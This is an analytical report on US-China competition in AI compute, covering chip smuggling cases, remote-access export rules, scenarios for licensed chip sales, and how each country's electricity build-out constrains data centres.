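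Court cases give a lower bound on smuggling, since prosecutors only charge what they find. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to the newsletter AI Central, prosecutors brought three more smuggling cases in March 2026 alone. The largest known case is an alleged plot by Supermicro executives, which ChinaTalk values at $2.6 billion.

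According to the Institute for Progress, an eight-chip H200 server cost $400,000 to $500,000 in 2025, and an eight-chip B300 server would cost about $530,000. At those prices, the $2.6 billion in the Supermicro allegation would buy about 46,000 H200s or 39,000 B300s, equivalent to between 46,000 and 98,000 H100e. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median by 72,000 H100e after the news, which is in the middle of that range. If prosecutors are right, this one plot accounts for about a quarter of a year's smuggling.

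A larger case became public in November 2026. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had been under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company over his ties to a Megaspeed executive whom press reports described as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed the executive was a spy.

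Accounts of the amount involved differ. A Fortune commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), says that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a figure of more than $7 billion for sales to China that the executive's ties to Huang enabled. $7 billion would buy 230,000 H100e if spent on H100s at about $30,000 each, and $10 billion would buy 625,000 H100e if spent on B300s at $40,000. Even the lower number is half of ChinaTalk's central estimate for all smuggling up to spring 2026. However, some of these chips may be in South-East Asian data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, in which case they belong in another row of the table.

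The affair also raised doubts about enforcement. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security, and that it delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the list on 23 November, after the scandal broke.

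Smuggled memory adds computing power that a search for Nvidia chips would miss. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use this memory to build Ascend chips equivalent to about 150,000 H100s in 2026, a sixth of Huawei's output for the year, though the estimate is highly speculative.

### Dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. It stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

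The Institute for Progress cites reports that Huawei illicitly obtained 2.9 million Ascend 910B dies from TSMC through 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about 1.1 million H100e if Huawei could package all of them. That equals the estimated output of all China's chip designers in 2026.

Huawei appears to have used most of these dies by the end of 2025. Its 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs would have needed about 1.9 million dies if a fifth failed in packaging. If all of those dies came from TSMC, about a million were left, enough for roughly 400,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 in 2026. Huawei may therefore have needed few Chinese-made dies for the 910C. The Institute for Progress noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and that China might not yet have made such chips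 at home in volume. The Ascend 950, with its smaller dies and partly Chinese memory, is a better test of what SMIC and CXMT can do.

A repeat would be harder. Under a rule from January 2025, a foundry must presume that an order for an advanced processor is for a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, or has a parent company there. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to rely on a subsidiary in a third country.

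### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Remote access means using a chip in someone else's data centre over a network. Chinese companies used remote access on a large scale because it was legal. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. An operator could therefore buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company that could not have imported them.

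A Chinese company would have needed a licence to buy the same chips for its own overseas subsidiary. Some companies began to doubt this after Washington abandoned a broader Biden-era rule, but guidance on 31 May 2026 confirmed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The legal difference between owning and renting chips pushed Chinese companies towards outside operators.

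The deals ranged from modest to very large. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes INF Tech's rental of 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and a $1.2 billion arrangement by Tencent. Pilz and Khan's 670,000 B300e is about 1.7 million H100e, near the top of ChinaTalk's range for the spring. Some of the difference probably reflects growth. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure Nvidia capacity overseas before Washington acted.

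The rented chips noticeably narrow the American lead. Pilz and Khan put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 8.1 to 1, counting by the nationality of the user. If Chinese companies lost the third of their compute that is abroad, the ratio would rise to about 12 to 1, or slightly more if American companies took over the chips.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the US government had reasons to leave rentals alone, because open access let it see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and allowed it to threaten restrictions later. The government could already have attached conditions to chip exports to limit remote access, but it had not done so.

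*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice.

### What the United States restricted in November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

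The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not prohibit rentals outright.

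Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would exceed it several times over. The threshold also applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one cluster over several buildings. To keep 1.7 million H100e without licences, Chinese companies would need more than 2,200 separate sites, each just under the threshold.

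Other parts of the rule affect how much compute Chinese companies will actually lose:

- **Existing services.** A data centre that already provides compute above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Most of the rented compute could therefore still be in use in December 2026.
- **Later changes.** An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving large Chinese customers after it has bought the chips.
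- **Recommender systems.** The requirement does not apply to commercial systems that choose products or posts for users. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba run these systems on a large scale, and the same chips can train language models, so much depends on whether operators know what their customers run.
- **Five countries.** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this part if the required reports are filed.

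The rule may still change, because the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule as closing the rental loophole. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls it the most serious effort so far but argues that significant loopholes remain.

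The November rule is aimed at overseas data centres and does little about those inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had pointed out in May that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so the Bureau has few tools to control who rents them.

Congress could extend export controls to cloud computing itself, so that the government would no longer have to act through the sale of chips. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In mid-November International Business Times still described it as a bill that had passed the House. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would build tracking technology into exported chips. The restrictions on remote access that applied in early December therefore came from the executive branch,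 which could also relax them.

None of these measures stops companies outside China from running Chinese models on American chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure gives those models a platform to spread. When a cloud company offers an openly released Chinese model to its customers, it supplies the computing power to run the model but rents none to the developer. Counts of Chinese remote access leave out this computing power, which helps Chinese companies win users more than it helps them train their next models.

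### How much could licensed sales change the lead?

In October 2025, when Washington was considering whether to allow sales of the B30A chip to China, the Institute for Progress estimated how much new compute the United States and China would each acquire in 2026 under nine scenarios. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much as China. Even a conservative level of B30A sales would reduce that ratio to 4.0 or less.

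The calculation starts from American-designed chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s and Chinese-designed chips equivalent to 167,000. American customers get three-quarters of the American-designed chips that don't go to China, and customers in allied countries get the rest. With no exports or smuggling to China, the United States gets the equivalent of about 5.17 million B300s, 31 times China's 167,000.

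| Scenario for 2026 | New compute for China (million B300-equivalents) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0.17 | 31 times |
| No exports, smugglers take 4% of planned American production | 0.44 | 11.2 to 11.7 times |
| China buys B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned production | 1.3 | 3.3 to 4.0 times |
| China buys B30As equal to 45% of Nvidia's planned production | 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
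| China buys 45% of all American designers' planned production | 3.3 | from 1.6 times to a Chinese lead of 1.1 times |

The ranges depend on whether factories can make more chips to meet Chinese demand. If they can, American customers still get everything they would have bought, but if they can't, three of every four chips that go to China would otherwise have gone to the United States. The 26 percent comes from China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, and the 45 percent is based on a scenario in which Chinese companies stockpile chips as they stockpiled chipmaking machines in 2024.

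This calculation counts a B300-equivalent as about 3.8 H100e instead of the usual 2.5 because it uses the B300's speed at 4-bit precision. This makes the American position look stronger, since Huawei's 910C and the older Nvidia chips in China gain nothing from 4-bit arithmetic. In its December 2025 paper on the H200, the Institute for Progress put the American advantage without sales or smuggling at 21 times if developers used 8-bit precision and 49 times if they made full use of 4-bit precision. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

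More recent production figures lower the starting point only a little. On Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, American designers would make about 34 million H100e and Chinese designers 1.1 million, which would give an advantage of 23 times by the same method. The smuggling estimate makes a bigger difference. The 4 percent in the table assumes that smugglers took the same share in 2026 as CNAS's figure implies for 2024. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 is closer to 2 percent of that year's American production, which would give an advantage of 16 times instead of 11 or 12.

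The 31-fold figure is for a year of perfect enforcement and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent. It also covers only new compute, which is why it is so much higher than the ratios of 8 or 10 to 1 for all the compute in use. But the drop from 31 to 4 does not depend much on these details, because China makes so few chips that receiving a quarter of Nvidia's production would multiply its annual supply almost eightfold.

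The B30A's smaller size would not have protected the lead, since a buyer can link more of them together. The Institute for Progress estimated that, compared with an equally powerful B300 cluster, a B30A cluster would cost 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for networking and 0.8 times as much for energy. Servers make up 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so the whole B30A cluster would cost about 24 percent more. Training on H200s would cost about 50 percent more. The Chinese government could subsidise either amount.

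### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argues that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei loses customers, revenue and the experience that would improve its products. American companies earn the money instead, and Washington could threaten to cut off the supply. Beijing seems to accept part of this reasoning, since it would have had less reason to turn away the H20 if it thought Nvidia's sales didn't hurt Huawei.

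The critics reply that Huawei already sells everything it can make. If memory and factory capacity limit its output, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's compute without replacing a Huawei chip. The Institute for Progress also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese companies whatever Washington does, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. IAPS says the United States cannot feasibly control who uses the chips once they are in China, so sales would help military users too. David Feith of the Hudson Institute calls compute China's main chokepoint and warns that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it.

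For the next year or two, the critics have the better evidence. The recent jump in quoted prices for the Ascend 950DT suggests that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, when Huawei could use the extra revenue to expand, but it requires Beijing to let Chinese companies become dependent on Nvidia. Beijing's treatment of the H20 is evidence against its allowing this.

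Rhodium Group estimates how US policy would affect the American compute advantage in 2027, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to H200 licences, would raise the advantage from 6 times to 12 times. In a more transactional scenario, Washington would let Chinese companies keep renting compute, but only from the large American cloud providers, and the advantage would peak at 7 times that year. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is between the two, because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House to keep Washington from committing fully to either.

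## Which country is adding electricity faster, and is the United States short of it?

China is adding electricity much faster. In 2025 it added about 540 GW of generating capacity, while the United States added 53 GW of large power plants and batteries. The United States has enough electricity in total, but few places where a developer can get several hundred megawatts within a year or two. This has delayed data centres and made their power more expensive, but there is little evidence so far that it has left large numbers of AI chips idle.

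### Official figures for 2025 and 2026

People often compare the 434 GW of wind and solar power that China added in 2025 with 53 GW of new American capacity. Both numbers are correct. China's National Energy Administration counted 315.07 GW of new solar and 119.33 GW of new wind, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The American figure comes from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency.

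The two numbers cover different things, however. The American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. It leaves out small solar systems, mostly on roofs, which grew by 6.3 GW according to Electrek (2026). The Chinese number includes rooftop panels but no batteries, coal or gas. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that China's thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, grew 6 percent, or about 85 GW, to just over 1,500 GW.

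| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | 3,890 GW | 1,281 GW, plus 60 GW of small-scale solar |
| Electricity in 2025 | 10,368 TWh used | 4,429 TWh generated, plus 93 TWh from small-scale solar |
| Growth in use in 2025 | about 490 TWh | about 83 TWh |
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW, plus 6 GW of small-scale solar |
| Capacity added in 2026 | about 270 GW by the end of October | about 28 GW by the end of June |

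The American totals for 2025 come from EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, and the Chinese figure for electricity use comes from China Information News (2026).

Official figures differ on how fast Chinese electricity is growing. Total use rose 5.0 percent in 2025, but China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reports that generation rose only 2.2 percent, or about 210 TWh. The Bureau's total of 9,716 TWh covers only larger producers, so it leaves out most rooftop solar. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because smaller producers would have had to add 280 TWh of their roughly 650 TWh in a single year. Depending on which figures are used, China's increase was between two and a half and six times the American one.

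China is building more slowly in 2026. Capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Solar grew by about 130 GW in the first ten months of the year, roughly half as much as in the same months of 2025. Developers had rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when new solar and wind farms lost their guaranteed prices. An industry forecast in Webull's *China Telecommunication Union* was still for more than 400 GW of new capacity in 2026. China can reach that if it adds about 140 GW in the last two months of the year, as it did in 2025.

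American developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, including 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas, but they will probably fall short. They had planned 64 GW for 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), and built 53 GW. In the first half of 2026 they completed 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries, 5.5 GW of onshore wind and 2.7 GW of gas, according to EIA data cited in Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar*. In 2025, 44 percent of the year's new solar capacity opened by June. If 2026 follows the same pattern, developers will add about 26 GW of solar.

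### From gigawatts to average output

China's solar capacity overtook its coal capacity in July 2026, with 1,286 GW against 1,285 GW, according to Global Times' *China’s installed solar power generating capacity surpasses coal power* (2026). But coal supplied 49.7 percent of the country's electricity in the first half of the year (Chu, 2026, *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time*), while solar supplied about 11 percent of the electricity China used in 2025. A gigawatt of coal capacity therefore delivered roughly four times as much energy as a gigawatt of solar.

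Multiplying each addition by a capacity factor makes the sources comparable. For the United States, North American Clean Energy gives official 2025 factors of 24.4 percent for large solar farms, 34.2 percent for wind and 58.4 percent for gas. The Chinese factors must be calculated from output. Solar's 11 percent share of output came from an average of about 1,040 GW of panels, which implies a capacity factor of 13 percent. China's State Council (2026) reports that wind and solar together supplied 22 percent of output, which implies a capacity factor of about 22 percent for wind. Coal's share implies a factor of about 46 percent.

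| Added in 2025 | China: capacity | China: average output | US: capacity | US: average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 41 GW | 33.5 GW | 7.7 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 26 GW | about 5.5 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Coal and gas | about 85 GW | 39 GW | about 5.5 GW | 3 GW |
| Batteries | not counted | none | 15 GW | none |
| Total | about 520 GW | about 106 GW | about 59 GW | about 13 GW |

The table leaves out about 20 GW of Chinese hydropower, nuclear and other plants. The 17 percent capacity factor for small American solar systems is an assumption, and the split between American wind and gas is approximate. The gas capacity factor is probably for efficient plants that run most of the time, so it may be too high for new plants that run only at peak demand.

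China's advantage in average output is about eight to one. This happens to match the ratio of 434 to 53, because the errors in that comparison cancel out. The comparison overstates China's lead because Chinese wind and solar farms produce less per gigawatt than American ones, but understates it because it leaves out China's new coal plants and counts American batteries as generation.

If China's new plants ran at these capacity factors all year, they would supply about 930 TWh, nearly twice the largest estimate of growth in electricity use, so older plants ran less. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026) reports that the average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output from January to October 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, a capacity factor of 33 percent, down from 36. Part of China's building programme has therefore added spare capacity, which is useful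 to anyone who wants to connect a large data centre quickly.

### What makes Chinese power usable for data centres

Data centres need electricity day and night, and China's coal plants can provide it. China mined 4.83 billion tonnes of coal in 2025 (National Bureau of Statistics, *Energy Production in December 2025*, 2026), roughly half of the world's output. Raising the average output of its coal plants from 46 to 60 percent of capacity would yield about 180 GW more. Grid operators need some of that margin for cold evenings and for dry years, when hydropower falls short, but a tenth of it would run more than a dozen sites the size of Colossus 2.

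China also moves electricity over very long distances on ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at 800 kilovolts or more to reduce losses. For a given amount of power, doubling a line's voltage halves the current and cuts the heat lost in the wire by three-quarters. One line, opened in 2019, carries up to 12 GW about 3,300 kilometres from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east. State-owned companies own nearly all the grid and the central government approves the routes, so provincial governments and landowners have less power to block a line than states and landowners do in the United States.

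A national plan called East Data, West Computing moves the data centres closer to the power. The government launched it in 2022 and named eight regional hubs containing ten data-centre clusters. The clusters include Horinger, Wuhu and the Zhangjiakou area, where Alibaba's Zhangbei site stands. A follow-up plan in 2023 set a target for the hubs to host at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Grid companies therefore know years ahead where the demand will be and can build substations and lines before the servers arrive.

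Western provinces also offer low electricity prices. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. With the subsidy, a kilowatt-hour cost about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents), compared with an average of about 9 cents for American industry. The subsidy partly makes up for the extra electricity that Chinese chips need.

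### Curtailment, distance and the rest of the economy

China can't use everything its wind and solar farms could produce. When output exceeds what local customers and transmission lines can take, grid operators order some farms to produce less, which is called curtailment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in *Electricity 2026* (2026) that China curtailed 4.1 percent of wind and 3.2 percent of solar generation in 2024. Preliminary data for 2025 put both above 5 percent, according to AEA's summary of the IEA's findings.

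At 5 percent, China lost about 120 TWh in 2025, an average of nearly 14 GW. That is slightly more than the average output of all the generating capacity the United States added that year. It would be enough to run all the AI chips in China, which would draw about 7 GW of IT power if they were as efficient as those at Horinger. But the surplus comes mainly on sunny or windy days in particular places, and a data centre built to use it would still need coal or batteries at night.

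Distance matters less for AI than for many other kinds of computing. A signal travels through 1,500 kilometres of optical fibre and back in about 15 milliseconds. DeepSeek's users typically wait 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer, so most would not notice the extra delay. Training a model involves no waiting users. Securities trading and some industrial systems need nearby computers. Data centres in western China have struggled to find customers, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that some were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

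Most of China's new electricity goes to users other than data centers. Industry and construction used 6,637 TWh in 2025, one and a half times what American utilities generated. Services and homes accounted for half of the year's growth in electricity use. Use for charging electric vehicles rose by nearly 50 percent, and use by internet and related services by more than 30 percent, according to China's State Council. The IEA expects total Chinese demand to grow 5.5 percent in 2026 (*Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, 2026). Webull forecast tight summer supplies in some regions.

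The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 100 TWh in China in 2024, or 1 percent of the country's electricity, compared with about 185 TWh and more than 4 percent in the United States. In a shortage, the Chinese government could protect the power supply for AI by asking a few steel or aluminium plants to cut production.

### Why American projects wait

American electricity use barely grew for more than a decade, so utilities and their suppliers had little reason to expand. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts growth of close to 2 percent a year through 2030, which would add nearly 90 TWh, or about 10 GW of average demand, each year. China has handled much faster growth for decades, while American companies have to rebuild their ability to expand.

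The wait often starts with grid connection. A developer applies to the grid operator, whose engineers check whether the proposed power plant would overload any lines and how much the upgrades would cost. If one developer in the queue withdraws, the engineers may have to repeat the studies for others. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of proposed plants and batteries in American queues at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of the country's existing power plants. A typical project completed in 2023 took almost five years from application to operation. Most proposals are never built. Only 13 percent of the capacity in applications filed between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

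Data centres also have to queue for grid connections. In 2024, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, said that large new sites might wait up to seven years. But these queues exaggerate demand, because developers often request power for one project in several places. By late 2025, Texas had requests for more than 200 GW, over twice the highest demand its grid had ever met.

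Gas plants can run at any hour, but they need turbines, and three companies make most of the large ones. GE Vernova, the biggest American supplier, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for 83 GW, about four years of production at its target rate. Gas capacity under development rose 62 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026). But only three large combined-cycle plants, the efficient kind that can run most of the time, opened in the first half of 2026, and Inside Climate News expects the wave of new ones to arrive in a few years. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, name turbine supply and uncertainty about data-centre demand as the main obstacles.

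Transformers are scarce too. Power plants need them to raise the voltage for transmission, and data centres need them to lower it. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American supply of large power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand that year. Buyers were waiting about two and a half years for one. Manufacturers are expanding, but each large transformer is custom-built, which takes skilled workers months, and only one American company makes the special steel for its core.

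Permitting delays are worst for transmission lines. A line that crosses several states usually needs approval from each of them, and a federal environmental review if it crosses federal land. The consultancy Grid Strategies found that American companies completed only 55 miles of new high-voltage lines in 2023, down from nearly 4,000 in 2013. Federal policy has also delayed or stopped offshore wind projects. SunZia, the New Mexico wind project that provided most of the new wind capacity in the first half of 2026, had been in development for about a decade.

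Local residents can block the data centre itself because of noise, water use, the loss of farmland or the effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Many of these projects will go ahead later or elsewhere, so the totals measure delay better than lost capacity.

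### Forecasts of a shortfall

The best-known estimate came from Morgan Stanley, which forecast in 2025 that American data centres would be 44 GW short of power through 2028. The figure is the gap between the power new data centres will need and what developers can expect from the grid and from projects under construction. It excludes most workarounds, such as on-site generators, which the bank's analysts expected to close much of the gap.

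OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" with China in an October 2025 letter to the White House. The letter noted that China had added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and it urged the United States to build 100 GW a year. The United States built about half that in 2025, and would fall short in 2026 even if it built everything planned. The comparison shows how much faster China builds, but it is a poor guide to how much electricity American data centres need, because the United States can run more chips than China without matching the electricity that Chinese factories use.

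TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* makes a more extreme claim and suggests that the AI boom could halt by 2030. Such ratios depend heavily on whether analysts count requests for power as demand.

A more direct test compares the chips American companies are buying with the power the country is adding. Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power for the equivalent of about 460,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 chips, or about 2 kW per chip. At that rate, the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would need about 12 GW. If three-quarters of them go to American companies that install them in the United States, those chips would need about 9 GW of IT power, or perhaps 11 GW with cooling. Google's and Amazon's own chips could bring the total to around 16 GW.

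That is more than the average output of all the generation the United States added in 2025. It is about equal to the average output of what the country will add in 2026 if developers complete five-sixths of their plans, as they did in 2025. Other customers need more electricity too. The country can meet demand for now because existing gas plants can run for more hours, some new chips replace old ones, and American companies install part of their chips abroad. But if each year's new chips needed twice as much power by 2028, the United States would have to build generation much faster than it does today.

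Official statistics don't yet show how close the United States is to the limit. The IEA found that data centres accounted for about half of American demand growth in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. Their share was about 40 TWh, an average of less than 5 GW. The EIA has no complete count of how much electricity data centres use. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that on 27 November 2026 the agency proposed an annual survey of every site of 1 MW or more, which would replace estimates with figures from about 1,400 respondents.

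### Ways around the grid

The quickest way to avoid the connection queue is to generate electricity on site. Colossus 2 uses gas turbines next to the data centre. Other developers use engines like those in ships, or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Small turbines and engines are less efficient than a large plant, but developers can get them sooner and add them in steps. Amazon has confirmed it will be the main customer of a proposed 7.6 GW gas plant in Texas, which would supply a data centre and be one of the largest gas plants in the world. A project of that size still depends on the supply of large turbines.

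Batteries help because grids usually run short for only a few hours at a time. A battery that charges at night or midday and discharges in the evening lets the same power plants and lines serve more customers. The United States had 55.7 GW of large batteries at the end of September 2026, up from 37.5 GW a year earlier, and developers plan to add 24.3 GW by September 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). The EIA (2026) lists plans for 26 GW in all of 2027. Most American batteries run for only a few hours at full output, so they can't replace power plants during a week of cold, still weather.

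Flexible demand works on the same principle. If a data centre agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain, the utility doesn't have to build for that extra peak. The operator can pause or slow a training run, or send users' requests to another region. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new users to cut back in emergencies. Researchers at Duke University calculated the same year that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25 percent over the year, mostly for a few hours at a time. That is well above Morgan Stanley's 44 GW. The estimate covers generation, however, and a local line or substation may still be too small.

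American companies can also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners are planning a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example. This keeps the chips under American ownership, and it would not reduce the American lead if compute is counted by the user's nationality. However, it puts the chips under another government's jurisdiction, where theft or seizure may be harder to prevent.

### Are chips sitting idle?

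Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the most direct testimony in November 2025, when he said the company's biggest problem was no longer a shortage of chips but of power and of finished buildings close to it. Without them, he said, Microsoft might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. He gave no number, and he was talking about buildings as well as electricity.

The same month, Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, each designed for about 48 MW, might stand empty for years because the local utility could not supply them. These are the clearest documented cases of finished data centres left waiting for power, but they are small compared with a 1 GW campus, and their owners are unlikely to have installed expensive chips before power was available.

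If power shortages were leaving large numbers of chips unused, buyers would probably start to delay orders, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make far more computing power in 2026 than ever before, and the largest American sites have kept growing. Warnings have continued, though. International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026) said in September that AI's pace was increasingly in conflict with the energy system's slower timetable. Companies may also be hiding unused chips, since few would want to tell investors that billions of dollars of equipment was waiting in a warehouse.

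### Will power slow the United States, or only cost more?

Long lead times are the best argument that power will slow American AI before 2030. A company that orders a large turbine today may not receive it before 2029 or 2030, however much it pays, and a new transmission line can take a decade. So developers have already planned most of the large plants that will open by 2028, and solar and batteries dominate those plans. Meanwhile, the power needs of new chips are growing quickly.

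Some regions have already run out of spare capacity. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future years. In December 2025, its auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability target, even though prices reached the maximum allowed. Workarounds could also hit limits. If every developer wants on-site gas, small turbines and engines will have long waiting lists too, and the largest training clusters may need several gigawatts in one place.

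The opposing argument starts from the low cost of electricity relative to chips. Doubling the price of energy would make a B300 cluster only about 10 percent more expensive, according to the Institute for Progress's cost breakdown. A 1 GW data centre costs about $38 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt. If servers make up 70 percent of that and lose their value over five years, each year of waiting wastes about $5 billion. Electricity for the same site costs about $530 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. A company would therefore do better to pay twice as much for power than to wait even two months for cheaper power.

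AI companies can thus outbid most other users for turbines, batteries and gas. They can also pay owners to keep old coal plants open, and Taylor and Reolfi find that coal retirements have already slowed. Developers are mostly going ahead with their gas plans. At the start of 2025 they planned 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel capacity, and they cancelled only 1.5 GW of it during the year. Other customers bear part of the cost, because their bills rise when demand grows faster than supply.

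For 2026 and 2027, the second argument fits the evidence better. Data centres are getting power, though later and at a higher price than their owners wanted, and few cases of stranded equipment have been documented. The risk is greater in 2028 and 2029, because demand from new chips may by then have outgrown the quick workarounds while many of the large gas plants now on order are still unfinished. The largest sites could plausibly be delayed by a year or two. Such a delay would help China only if Chinese companies had enough chips to take advantage of it.

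## Can plentiful electricity make up for scarce chips?

Plentiful electricity can't yet make up for China's shortage of chips. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with Huawei chips, China would need about 48 GW of data-centre power, which it could plausibly supply. But it would need about 30 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei will make only 1.5 million AI chips of all types this year. Low electricity prices help little, because a year's electricity for a large site costs only 1 or 2 percent as much as the site itself.

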